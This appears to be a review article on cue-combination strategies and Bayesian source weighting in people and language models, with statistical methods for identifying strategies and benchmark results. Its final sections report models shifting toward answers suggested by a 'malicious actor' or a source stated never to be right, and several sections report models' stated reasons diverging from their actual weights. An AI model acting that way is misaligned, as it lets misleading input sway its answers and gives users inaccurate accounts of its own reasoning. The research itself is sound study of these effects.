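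### Validity raised to a personal exponent

The automated system of Jagadish and colleagues tested a mixture of separate strategies against one adjustable rule. It ran ten online experiments with 25 people each, in which participants chose between products using positive or negative ratings from experts whose accuracy was shown on the screen. The winning model was the one introduced earlier, in which each person weights cues by their validity raised to a personal exponent. An exponent near 0 gives tallying, an exponent of 1 gives weighting by raw validity, and a large exponent gives take-the-best. The model also allows for noise in the choice and for occasional random answers.

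A rival theory was that people switch from trial to trial between take-the-best and a weighted sum. Jagadish and colleagues compared both theories with the proportion of people who chose each option. The mean squared error was 0.0097 for the exponent model and 0.0482 for the switching model. The exponent model also had the lowest error on the older data from the panel of four experts, at 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the weighted additive rule, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying. Two other research groups had independently arrived at a similar model.

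In cases A and B, exponents from about 2.2 to 4.8 give the same answers as Bayes' rule for independent sources. Lower exponents give the weaker sources too much influence, and exponents of about 4.9 or higher give the same answers as take-the-best.

The result supports a single adjustable rule, at least for describing choices. It is weaker evidence about the mental process behind them, because the comparison pooled the answers of 25 people per experiment, and an average over people with different exponents can hide how each of them decides. Participants also did not have to search for cues, which is when the stopping rule of take-the-best applies.

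With graded ratings, the system found that an advantage counts for more at the low end of the scale. In a preregistered follow-up, new participants chose, for example, between an advantage of 1 over 0 on one expert's rating and an advantage of 5 over 4 on another's. They preferred the low-end advantage 58 percent of the time. In a second test, moving whole sets of ratings up the scale changed choices by only 3 percentage points.

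### Sight and touch

In perception, people can weight sources almost optimally without being told how reliable they are. In *Humans Integrate Visual and Haptic Information in a Statistically Optimal Fashion* (2002), Ernst and Banks had people judge the height of a ridge by sight, touch or both, and added varying amounts of noise to the image. They used the precision of each sense alone to calculate the weights that inverse-variance weighting would give, and the weights people used were close to these.

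They then made the seen and felt heights differ slightly. People's judgements were close to those predicted from the calculated weights. People relied mostly on sight when the image was clear, and mostly on touch as the noise increased. Their judgements were also more precise when they used both senses than when they used only one, as the theory predicts.

This is consistent with the stock-market results. When people combine sight and touch, they are estimating a quantity, so even a weak source should move the answer a little, and they have had a lifetime of practice. Most people have had little practice at turning a stated accuracy, such as 80 percent, into a weight.

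### Credibility and advice

When the sources are other people, credibility affects judgements in roughly the right direction. In *Combining Information from Sources That Vary in Credibility* (1976), Birnbaum, Wong and Wong had people judge the value of used cars from estimates by sources who differed in mechanical expertise, and the likeableness of a person from descriptions by acquaintances who had known the person for different lengths of time. More credible sources had more influence, and each source had less influence when the others were more credible.

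A weighted average behaves in this way, because the weights are shares of a total:

judgement = sum of (weight × value) ÷ sum of weights

Averaging is the right kind of rule for estimating the price of a car, but it can go wrong for a yes/no question. If a source that is 90 percent accurate says yes and an independent source that is 60 percent accurate agrees, the probability of yes should rise from 90 to 93 percent. Someone who averages the two percentages becomes less confident instead, even though the second source supports the first.

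People also have an opinion of their own to weigh against what they hear. Yaniv and Kleinberger studied this in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) by asking people to estimate the dates of historical events, showing them another person's estimate and letting them revise. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

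Someone who first says 1850, hears 1870 and settles on 1856 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. If the two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5. People typically moved less than halfway toward the advice, which Yaniv and Kleinberger call egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not those for the adviser's. Participants gave better advisers more weight, but an adviser could lose a good reputation faster than gain one.

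### The order of the evidence

People's conclusions also depend on the order in which they meet the evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn's *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992) explains this with a model in which the current belief serves as an anchor and each new item adjusts it. Belief runs from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, for someone who judges whether each item supports or opposes a hypothesis, the adjustments are:

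- supporting item: new belief = old belief + (1 − old belief) × strength
- opposing item: new belief = old belief − old belief × strength

The same opposing item thus lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Suppose belief starts at 0.5 and there are two items of strength 0.5, one for and one against. If the supporting item comes first, belief rises to 0.75 and then drops to 0.375. If the opposing item comes first, belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The later item has more influence in both orders, which psychologists call a recency effect. Adding log-odds for two equally strong, opposed reports would leave the belief at 0.5 in either order.

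Hogarth and Einhorn found that later items had more influence (recency) when people updated their belief after every item of mixed evidence. When people make a single judgement at the end of a short series of simple items, their model predicts that early items have more influence (primacy), because the first item becomes the anchor for the rest. An experimenter can therefore reverse the order effect by changing when people answer, without altering the evidence. Experimenters testing a language model have the same choice, since they can give it all the reports in one prompt or one at a time with an answer after each.

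## How can one tell which strategy a model is using?

To identify a model's strategy, researchers need test cases on which the strategies predict different answers, and many answers from the model to each case. They can then compare how well each strategy predicts the whole pattern of answers.

### Why accuracy is not enough

On the panel of four, take-the-best and the weighted additive rule differ in accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. If a model answers 1,000 such questions, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, nearly as large as that difference. Counting how often the model agrees with each rule hardly helps, because a model that always follows take-the-best still agrees with the weighted additive rule on 94.5 percent of questions. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) computes an efficiency score, the error of a reference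 rule divided by the model's error, but treats it as a measure of capability, not proof of a strategy.

Overlapping predictions have misled researchers before. The priority heuristic, a non-compensatory rule for choosing between gambles, did well in its inventors' first tests. But *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making* (Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner, 2011) points out that it made the same prediction as an established rival in 89 percent of the choices tested. Its performance dropped dramatically when researchers added more choices on which their predictions differ.

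### Choosing the test cases

Jekel and colleagues propose a procedure for finding cases that better distinguish strategies. It computes each candidate strategy's prediction for every possible case, measures the distance between each pair of predictions, and keeps the cases with the largest average distance. It then makes sure that every pair of strategies differs on at least one case. In simulations with known strategies, these cases identified the right strategy more often than randomly drawn cases did.

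The panel of four is small enough that one can choose cases by hand. The table adds a case C, on which take-the-best, the weighted additive rule and tallying all agree. It also includes two rules based on a report's position, and lists the reports in order of their sources' reliability, starting with either the most or the least reliable.

| Case and order | Take-the-best | Weighted additive rule | Tallying | First report | Last report |
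|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (90 against 80, 70, 60), best first | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| A, best last | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| B (90 against 70, 60), best first | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| B, best last | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| C (90, 80, 70 against 60), best first | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| C, best last | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Near-tie (90 against 80, 70), best first | yes | no, barely | no | yes | no |

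If the best source always came first, a model that simply followed the first report would appear to use take-the-best, and one that followed the last report would match tallying in cases A and B. Reversing the order of the reports distinguishes these position-based rules from take-the-best and tallying.

The near-tie is a poor test of strategy. The weighted additive rule favours "no" by only 2.23 to 2.20, a posterior of 51 percent, so a model that weighs the sources almost perfectly could easily answer "yes" and appear to be using take-the-best.

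The best source should support "no" in half of the questions, because otherwise a model that tends to answer "yes" would look as if it were using take-the-best. Case C shows how often the model makes mistakes when the strategies agree.

Simulated answers can show in advance whether a design will work. For each proposed experiment, the automated system of Jagadish and colleagues simulated both competing theories and checked whether the results differed clearly at the planned number of participants. When they tested the system on answers from known strategies, it recovered the strategies well, though less accurately when coin flips replaced half or three quarters of the answers.

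### Fitting the strategies to the answers

Suppose a model answers each of cases A, B and C 100 times, with order and answers balanced as above, and agrees with the 90 percent source 26 times in case A, 62 times in case B and 98 times in case C.

A method that Bröder and Schiffer introduced in 2003 assumes that the model follows one strategy and makes errors at a constant rate e. If k of n answers contradict the strategy, the likelihood of the answers is:

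likelihood = e^k × (1 − e)^(n − k)

The likelihood is highest when e equals k/n, the share of answers that contradict the strategy. The weighted additive rule predicts "no" in case A and "yes" in the other two, so 26 + 38 + 2 = 66 of the 300 answers contradict it, and e is 22 percent. It is 30 percent for tallying and 38 percent for take-the-best. Because e has to be the same in every case, the method allows for random slips but penalises a strategy that fails mainly in one case.

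A model with more free parameters can fit better even if it is wrong, so the comparison needs a penalty. One common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which lower is better:

BIC = number of free parameters × ln(n) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The exponent model, which raises each validity to a power before adding, has two free parameters. One is the exponent. The other, b, measures how consistently the model favours the side with the larger sum. If D is the sum for yes minus the sum for no:

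probability of yes = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × D))

The best fit has an exponent of about 3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 2.4 to 3.5, and b is about 2.9.

| Account of the 300 invented answers | Free parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent model | 2 | 278 |
| A separate rate of yes for each case, with no strategy | 3 | 284 |
| Weighted additive rule in log-odds, with more errors when the sums are close | 1 | 285 |
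| Weighted additive rule, constant error rate | 1 | 322 |
| Tallying, constant error rate | 1 | 372 |
| Take-the-best, constant error rate | 1 | 404 |
| Guessing | 0 | 416 |

Much of the improvement comes from dropping the constant error rate. A model that weighs evidence tends to choose less consistently when the two sides are close, and under a constant error rate this inconsistency counts as evidence against weighing. The account with no strategy, which consists of three separate percentages, serves as a check, because a strategy that predicts worse than it does has not explained the pattern. Among the strategies with a constant error rate, the weighted additive rule predicts best by a wide margin, but it still predicts worse than the account with no strategy.

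The exponent of 3 describes the model's behaviour but doesn't show whether it is appropriate. It would be appropriate if the sources were independent, but not if the three weaker ones had copied the same page.

BIC accounts for the number of parameters in a model but not for how much flexibility each one adds. Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or "error"?*, compare a strategy that allows up to 3 percent errors with one that allows up to 20 percent. Both have one parameter, but the second can fit many more patterns of answers. The paper recommends normalized maximum likelihood, which divides the model's maximum likelihood for the observed answers by the sum of its maximum likelihoods for every possible set of answers.

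### When a mixture looks like one strategy

A model that switches between strategies could have produced the same invented answers. Suppose it uses take-the-best for 25 percent of its answers, the weighted additive rule for 37.5 percent and tallying for 37.5 percent, with a 2 percent error rate. It would agree with the 90 percent source 26 percent of the time in case A, 62 percent in case B and 98 percent in case C, exactly as observed. The mixture has three free parameters, which gives it a BIC of 284. The exponent model has a lower BIC only because it has one fewer parameter.

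The mixture and the fitted exponent model make different predictions in an easier case, where only the 60 percent source reports and it reports yes. All three strategies then answer yes, so the mixture predicts yes 98 percent of the time. The exponent model predicts yes only about 65 percent of the time, because such a weak source barely changes the sum.

Pooling data across prompt wordings or models can also produce an apparent mixture of strategies. A model might follow take-the-best under one wording and tallying under another, so the average would not describe its behaviour under either. Researchers should therefore fit each wording and each model separately before combining them. When Davis-Stober and Brown reanalysed an older experiment on people, they found that a single strategy with errors described some participants best, and a mixture described others.

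### Regressing the answers on the cues

In policy capturing, a researcher collects many judgments and regresses them on the cues to estimate a weight for each cue. This doesn't require a list of candidate strategies. The idea goes back to Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person cannot observe the state of the world directly and has to judge it from cues. A second regression can predict the true state from the same cues, which lets the researcher compare the judge's weights with the weights that would work best.

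For yes/no answers from the panel, the regression has this form:

log-odds of answering yes = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + b₃c₃ + b₄c₄

Each c is 1 if that source reports yes, −1 if it reports no and 0 if it reports neither. The term b₀ measures the model's general tendency to answer yes. The ratios between the weights matter more than their size, because a model that answers more consistently gets larger weights for every source.

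A linear fit alone cannot rule out take-the-best. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 are non-compensatory, so adding up the sources with these weights gives the same answers as take-the-best on the panel. If a regression finds steep weights and predicts the answers almost perfectly, the model may be adding up all the sources or ignoring everything after the best one.

One can tell the strategies apart by testing whether the weaker sources lose influence when the best one has reported. Suppose the 80 percent source changes its report from no to yes. Under take-the-best, the change has no effect if the 90 percent source has reported, but it can reverse the answer if it hasn't. Under an additive rule, the change shifts the log-odds by the same amount either way.

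Researchers have to test for this interaction in log-odds, because percentages can show an interaction where there is none. Suppose a model's probabilities follow Bayes' rule. If only the 80 percent source reports, changing its report from no to yes raises the probability of yes from 20 to 80 percent. If the 90 percent source also reports yes, the same change raises the probability from 69 to 97 percent. The effect falls from 60 to 28 percentage points, even though the model simply adds the evidence. In log-odds, the effect is 2.77 in both cases.

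Experiments with two conflicting sources that differ only in reliability cannot distinguish the strategies. Take-the-best and the weighted additive rule both follow the more reliable source, and both switch when the experimenter swaps the reliabilities. The complete switch that Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-6 Sol is compatible with either strategy. Another part of their benchmark varies the sources' records, the quality of the current evidence, and whether the reports are independent. It includes all eight combinations of these cues, which lets them calculate whether the effect of one cue depends on another.

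### Probabilities, answers and written reasoning

When two strategies always give the same answers, one needs other kinds of data to tell them apart. *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (Glöckner, 2009) presents a method for studying people that combines their choices with other measures, such as decision times and confidence. For language models, the nearest equivalent to confidence is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, which gives a graded answer from a single run.

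In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) measured judgments by the difference in log probability between two answer words. He added up the probabilities of alternative spellings of each word and averaged over both orders of the answer options, because the preferred answer often depended on which option came first. He also excluded conditions from the main comparisons if the model gave the two words a combined probability of less than 30 percent.

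The weight a model gives to its own prior answer can be estimated precisely from token probabilities. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* does this for nine models, with standard errors below 0.02. Estimates based on which answers the models adopted put them in a similar order but were smaller for every model except Llama-3.1-70B, so the two kinds of estimates are not interchangeable.

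Next-token probabilities describe a model that answers immediately. Laubrock obtained them from reasoning models by leaving the reasoning block empty. A model that reasons first may follow a different strategy, which sampling complete answers captures. Sampling is less precise, however. With 50 samples, the share of yes answers has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, repeating the same prompt adds almost no information, so the researcher has to vary the wording or the case.

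The reasons a model gives often differ from those its choices imply. If a model writes that it trusts the most accurate source, it's better to treat that statement as a hypothesis and test it on diagnostic items.

### Can models report their own weights?

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models from four families, with and without extended reasoning, to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software options and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A logistic regression fitted to one set of choices predicted 80.4 percent of the choices in another set. The attribute the model named was the one that contributed most in the regression only 61 percent of the time.

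The definition of a match lowers that figure. A model's report matched only if it named the attribute that most strongly supported the option the regression predicted, so when the prediction was wrong, a model that named a reason for its actual choice could not match. If models always name an attribute that favours their choice, agreement on the correctly predicted choices is about 76 percent. The models' reports are thus informative, but not accurate enough to replace the fitted weights.

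Training can improve models' reports of how they weigh attributes. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that the models could not have guessed. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 choices by 100 invented decision-makers, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each decision-maker had random weights for five attributes, but these weights never appeared in the training text. In separate conversations, the models made new choices and reported how heavily they weighted each attribute.

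The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, which had not learned the preferences, were almost unrelated to the fitted weights. After further training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75 for decision-makers not in those examples. The training also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 and 0.40 to about 0.7.

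These results show that models can learn to report weights, but not that they do so by inspecting their own processing. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether learning the preferences simply taught the models to describe them.

### Comparing a model with an organisation

An organisation that delegates decisions to a model may want it to weigh evidence as its own staff do. Weller and Barkett (*Whose Alignment?*, 2026) fitted the same regression to 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions on the right to a fair trial and to ten models' decisions on the same cases. They compared each model's weights with the court's by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the relative weights are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they are opposed. The similarity ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Describing the court's weights in the prompt raised GPT-5.4-nano's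 similarity by 0.91. Models whose weights were more similar to the court's also predicted its decisions more accurately.

Similarity was much lower in a second study, which used a German bank's historical credit decisions. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5 percent of applicants as good risks, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68 percent as good risks. Their accuracies were close, at 52.5 and 48.3 percent, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown how much their policies differed.

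A model's weights can also be similar to an organisation's without being right. The bank had given weight to applicants' sex, marital status and whether they were foreign workers. When Weller and Barkett described the bank's weights in the prompt, the models relied more on legitimate cues, such as the state of the applicant's checking account, but did not rely more on the protected ones. The models' stated weights did not match this behaviour, since Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 percent of cases.

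The regressions include only the cues the researchers coded, and no interactions between them. If the court or a model decided each case by its first decisive feature, that strategy would appear in the results as a set of steep weights.

### Separating what a model perceives from what it uses

A small fitted weight can mean that the model gives a cue little importance, or that it has misread the cue. To tell these apart, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 models which of two responses was better overall, and separately which showed more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. They then predicted each model's overall choices from its own attribute judgments.

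Cao and colleagues set aside two models with severe position bias. Among the rest, pairs of models that preferred different responses still agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons. Their weights differed more. Weights from different models correlated at only 0.61 on average, while weights fitted to two halves of one model's data had reliabilities from 0.91 to 0.99. Cao and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from different priorities, but state that the weights describe the models' behaviour, not the computation inside them.

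Laubrock split the judge's side of Brunswik's lens into two steps. In his account, the model first encodes the cues in its internal activations and then reads an answer out of them. He measured the first step with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from the activations, and the second with the model's own answers. He tested six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions on judging whether a German text came from a human or an AI.

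The probes separated human texts from AI texts well, but the models did so poorly in their answers, often judging the human texts to be more AI-like. Low weights or poor answers therefore don't imply that the information is missing from the model. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, and simple word-frequency classifiers also separated these texts.

The readout can also be wrong for stated information. When the prompt changed the stated share of AI texts from 20 to 80 percent, Bayes' rule required a shift of 2.77 in log-odds. The base models shifted by less, and most post-trained models shifted by more.

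To test what controls the readout, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data of one base model. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically reversed on chat messages. Results from probes on the text itself changed little, so the training had mainly altered how the model used what it had already encoded.

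## Do models give more weight to more reliable sources?

Some models follow the source with the better record every time, and others give the same answer regardless of which source has the better record. Most of the models that ignore the record can still name the better source when asked. Stating a source's accuracy as a percentage changes some models' answers a great deal and others' hardly at all. Some small models move towards an answer even when the prompt describes its source as worse than guessing.

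### Swapping two track records

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues contains 500 fictional scenarios. In a typical scenario, a trusted record shows which cabinet held a reference binder at 10:00. Two observers then supply evidence about where the binder was at 12:00, and the model has to choose which of two cabinets the evidence better supports as its location at 14:00. The prompt also lists eight earlier cases for each observer, with a trusted check of whether the observer was right.

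In the history swap, the observers disagree. In one version, the observer who supports the first cabinet was right in seven of the eight earlier cases, and the other observer was right in four. The second version exchanges these records and changes nothing else. The swap effect is the rise, in percentage points, in how often the model chooses the second cabinet once its supporter has the better record. An effect of 0 means the records make no difference, and an effect of 100 means the model always follows the observer with the better record. The question of which observer had the better record is in a separate request, so the model doesn't see its answer when it chooses a cabinet.

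The choice has no official right answer, but Bayes' rule indicates which source to favor. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) derives exact targets for sources of uncertain reliability, starting from a prior under which every reliability from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Under that prior, a record of seven out of eight gets a log-odds weight of 1.39, the same as a source known to be 80 percent reliable, and a record of four out of eight gets 0. These weights match those in Li's study of AI judges. The answer should therefore follow the source with the better record in both versions, unless the 10:00 record outweighs it.

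These are the results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Names the better source (percent) | Swap effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

All eight models can tell which record is better, but their swap effects range from 0 to 100. Newer models aren't always more responsive, since Qwen3.8-27B showed a smaller swap effect than the two older Qwen models of the same size. The Qwen models answered without reasoning first, while the proprietary models ran with their providers' own settings, so reasoning may account for part of the gap between them.

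Wording also affects the size of the swap effect. GPT-5.4's was 6.3 points in the tightly controlled scenarios but 16.2 points in 80 scenarios written in more natural prose.

### Recognising reliability without using it

Misreading the records doesn't explain the weak effects. GPT-5.4 gave the exact number of correct reports 94.8 percent of the time when asked about a single source. For Qwen3.5-27B, the swap effect was still 0.7 points when Zhang and colleagues used only the scenarios in which the model had named the better source in both versions.

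However, a model can name the better of two unequal records with only a rough idea of each, and that may not be enough to give each source a sensible weight. When both sources had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.5-27B never recognised that the records were equal, while Grok 4.3 always did.

Real sources are harder to weigh, because the model has to know their reputation. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, mostly older ones, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that one of 132 news sites had given a certain figure, and measured how far the model revised its estimate. In matched pairs that differed only in the news site, the more reliable site produced the larger revision 51 to 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

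They also asked models to rate each site before revising. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with a composite of published reliability ratings, and the size of their revisions correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. Information about reliability was therefore lost both when the models judged a site and when they applied that judgement. Rating the site first raised the correlation between revisions and published reliability, but only to 0.09.

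A weak response to a source's reputation is easier to defend here than in the history swap. The models had to answer questions such as what the teacher-to-pupil ratio was in Angola in 1984, and a news site's general reputation is little evidence of whether it has the right figure.

### Do the effects reveal a strategy?

Since the history swap can't tell lexicographic and compensatory strategies apart, the part of the benchmark that combines three cues is a better place to look. It varies three things:

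- Both observers have good records (seven out of eight) or both have poor ones (four out of eight).
- The current evidence shows the full identifier of the object in question or only part of it.
- The two reports come from separate observations or from the same one.

The first three columns below each give the average effect of one cue in percentage points. The last column shows how much larger the effect of separate origins is when the records are good than when they are poor.

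| Model | Good records | Full identifier | Separate origins | Records × origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.3 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.7 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.7 | 8.7 | 55.0 | −37.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

In these results, GPT-6 Sol's choices depend almost entirely on one cue. This fits a lexicographic strategy, but it could also fit a compensatory one, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how much weight the model gives each cue. If good records are enough to settle the answer, a full identifier or a separate origin cannot change it, however much weight the model gives them. In a different comparison within the benchmark, separate origins moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points.

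A model that gives little weight to its sources' track records may still use other evidence. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether the reports had separate origins, but only weakly to how often their sources had been right.

The interactions are just as hard to interpret. For Grok 4.3, separate origins added about 32 points when the records were good and 5 when they were poor. This makes sense, because a second report from a source that is right half the time adds almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern, with separate origins adding about 36 points when the records were good and 74 when they were poor.

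Claude's pattern could fit either of two quite different rules, depending on how often it chose the reported answer in the least favourable case, where the sources had poor records and the reports shared an origin. If it did so 20 percent of the time, the published effects imply that good records would add about 1.9 in log-odds when the reports share an origin and 1.6 when they don't, which is close to simple addition. At 10 percent, the same effects imply additions of 2.3 and 0.4. Claude would then be relying on the records mainly when the reports shared an origin, as it would if it followed a rule of checking origins first.

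For the Qwen models, including interactions between the cues hardly improved predictions of new answers. This is expected if the effects of the cues add up, but the test is weak for source history because it barely affected these models' answers.

The design also leaves out the most informative case, case A, in which one strong source opposes several weaker ones. This case never arises because the two observers' records are always either both good or both poor. The results therefore show which cues affect each model's choices, but not whether several weak sources could outweigh a strong one.

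### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether a different prompt could make models use the records. They ran all 500 scenarios on three Qwen models and inserted one of four additions just before the question:

- a sham, with source labels and filler text of matching length but no relevant facts
- a restatement in prose of the facts about each source's history, evidence quality, origin and timing
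- a ledger with the same facts, organised by source
- the ledger plus a rule for weighing evidence.

The rule requires the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. It doesn't specify how much weight each factor should get.

| Swap effect (points) | Original | Sham | Restatement | Ledger | Ledger and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
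| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made both 27B models rely more on track records. Organising the facts in a ledger added little, and the rule had by far the largest effect. The sham didn't help, so the improvement came from the content of the additions, not their length.

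All five prompts contain the same evidence about the binder. A model that weighed it consistently would give the same answers each time, so at least some of the answers, to the original prompt or to the fuller ones, must depend on how the evidence was presented. Part of the rule's effect is probably instruction-following, since the rule mentions historical reliability. Still, the models were evidently able to use the records, which they mostly didn't do without help.

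The smallest model didn't respond in this way. The rule made it 22 points more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins, but its swap effect stayed below 1. Not every larger model responded either. In a separate test, adding the exact counts of correct reports to the prompt raised the swap effect to 21.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 23.0 for Qwen3.6-27B, but left it at 0.0 for Qwen3.8-27B.

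The additions didn't impair the models' ability to use directly stated facts. When another trusted record stated where the object was at 14:00, all three models answered correctly every time under all five prompts.

### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

A choice between two answers shows only whether the evidence crossed a threshold. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a single suggestion moves a model's probabilities. The researchers tested three small open-weight reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, on four-option questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. For each model, they picked 800 questions and one option per question, which could be right or wrong.

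Each model answered every question 200 or 500 times without a hint and the same number of times with each hint. Each hint was one sentence, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", or the same sentence with "my friend" or "my dog" in place of "a professor". The difference in log-odds between the answers with and without a hint is the weight the model gave to that hint.

In Qwen, the professor moved the named option by 3.86 on average and the dog by 2.40. In Gemma, the figures were 3.42 and 2.08. The friend had nearly the same effect as the dog in all three models.

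To judge these sizes, suppose that a source picks the right option with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It names option X with probability r if X is right, and with probability (1−r)/3 if another option is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of X by the ratio of the two, so the log-odds should shift by:

shift = ln(3r/(1−r))

The shift is zero for a source that is right 25 percent of the time, which is chance with four options, and negative for a less accurate source. By this formula, Qwen treated the professor as being right 94 percent of the time and the dog as being right 79 percent of the time.

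The models' responses to a hint fit Bayes' rule better in form than in size. Between starting probabilities of 10 and 90 percent, the average shift was roughly constant, and the hint only slightly changed the relative probabilities of the other three options. Bayes' rule also predicts the same shift on every question, but the shifts varied widely. When the dog easily swayed a model on a question, the friend usually did too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89.

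Guo and colleagues then stated the predictor's accuracy explicitly. The prompt described "an independent predictor" that was correct with a given probability and otherwise chose at random among the wrong options. They tested nine probabilities on 200 questions for each model.

| Stated accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | minus infinity | 2.00 | 1.72 |
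| 1 percent | −3.50 | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| 5 percent | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25 percent | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50 percent | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75 percent | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95 percent | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 99 percent | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |
| 100 percent | plus infinity | 4.41 | 2.10 |

Both models moved towards the predictor's answer even when the prompt stated that the predictor was never right. As the predictor's stated accuracy rose from 5 to 95 percent, the shift should have grown by 5.89, but it grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Qwen's shift at 95 percent was almost exactly right, so a test at that level alone would have made the model look well calibrated.

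The models can move away from an option when the prompt includes a hint against it. Saying that a professor thinks the answer is not X shifted Qwen by −3.1 and Gemma by −1.5. But an option suggested by "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" gained 0.44 in both models. When the hint appeared inside a retrieved web excerpt, a warning not to rely on the excerpt reduced the shift by 1 to 2 but left it clearly positive.

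Training may be part of the cause. When Guo and colleagues rewarded a small artificial model for following hints from two sources, it learned to follow even the source that carried no information. They don't claim that the three language models acquired the habit this way. Their results come from models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

### Sources described as 20, 50 or 90 percent reliable

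Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) found in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* that larger models do differ in this respect. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. Some prompts added a sentence such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option X", where X was always a wrong option. The table shows how often each model switched to X on questions it had answered correctly without the sentence.

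| Switched to the wrong option (percent) | 20 percent reliable | 50 percent reliable | 90 percent reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

The lowest numbers are not necessarily the best, because although every switch produced a wrong answer, the models had no access to that information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that one should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. Ravikiran and Vohra likewise decline to call the switches excessive deference.

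By that standard, a steep response is reasonable. The English questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. With ten options, a source that is right 90 percent of the time multiplies the odds of its option against any other by 81. At 50 percent the factor is 9, and at 20 percent it is 2.25. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 80 percent and the option the source names 2 percent should switch for the 90 percent source but not for the other two.

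Gemma's response comes closest to this pattern. GPT-5.4's answers look robust, but it got only 46 percent of the questions right without help, so following a source that really was right 90 percent of the time would have raised its accuracy. Qwen3-32B switched about as often for a source that is usually wrong as for one that is usually right.

How much a model should defer to a source depends on the model as well as the source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* finds that the more competent a model is, the more reliable a source must be to improve the model's answers. It also finds that no rule based on the source alone was optimal for any of the nine models tested.

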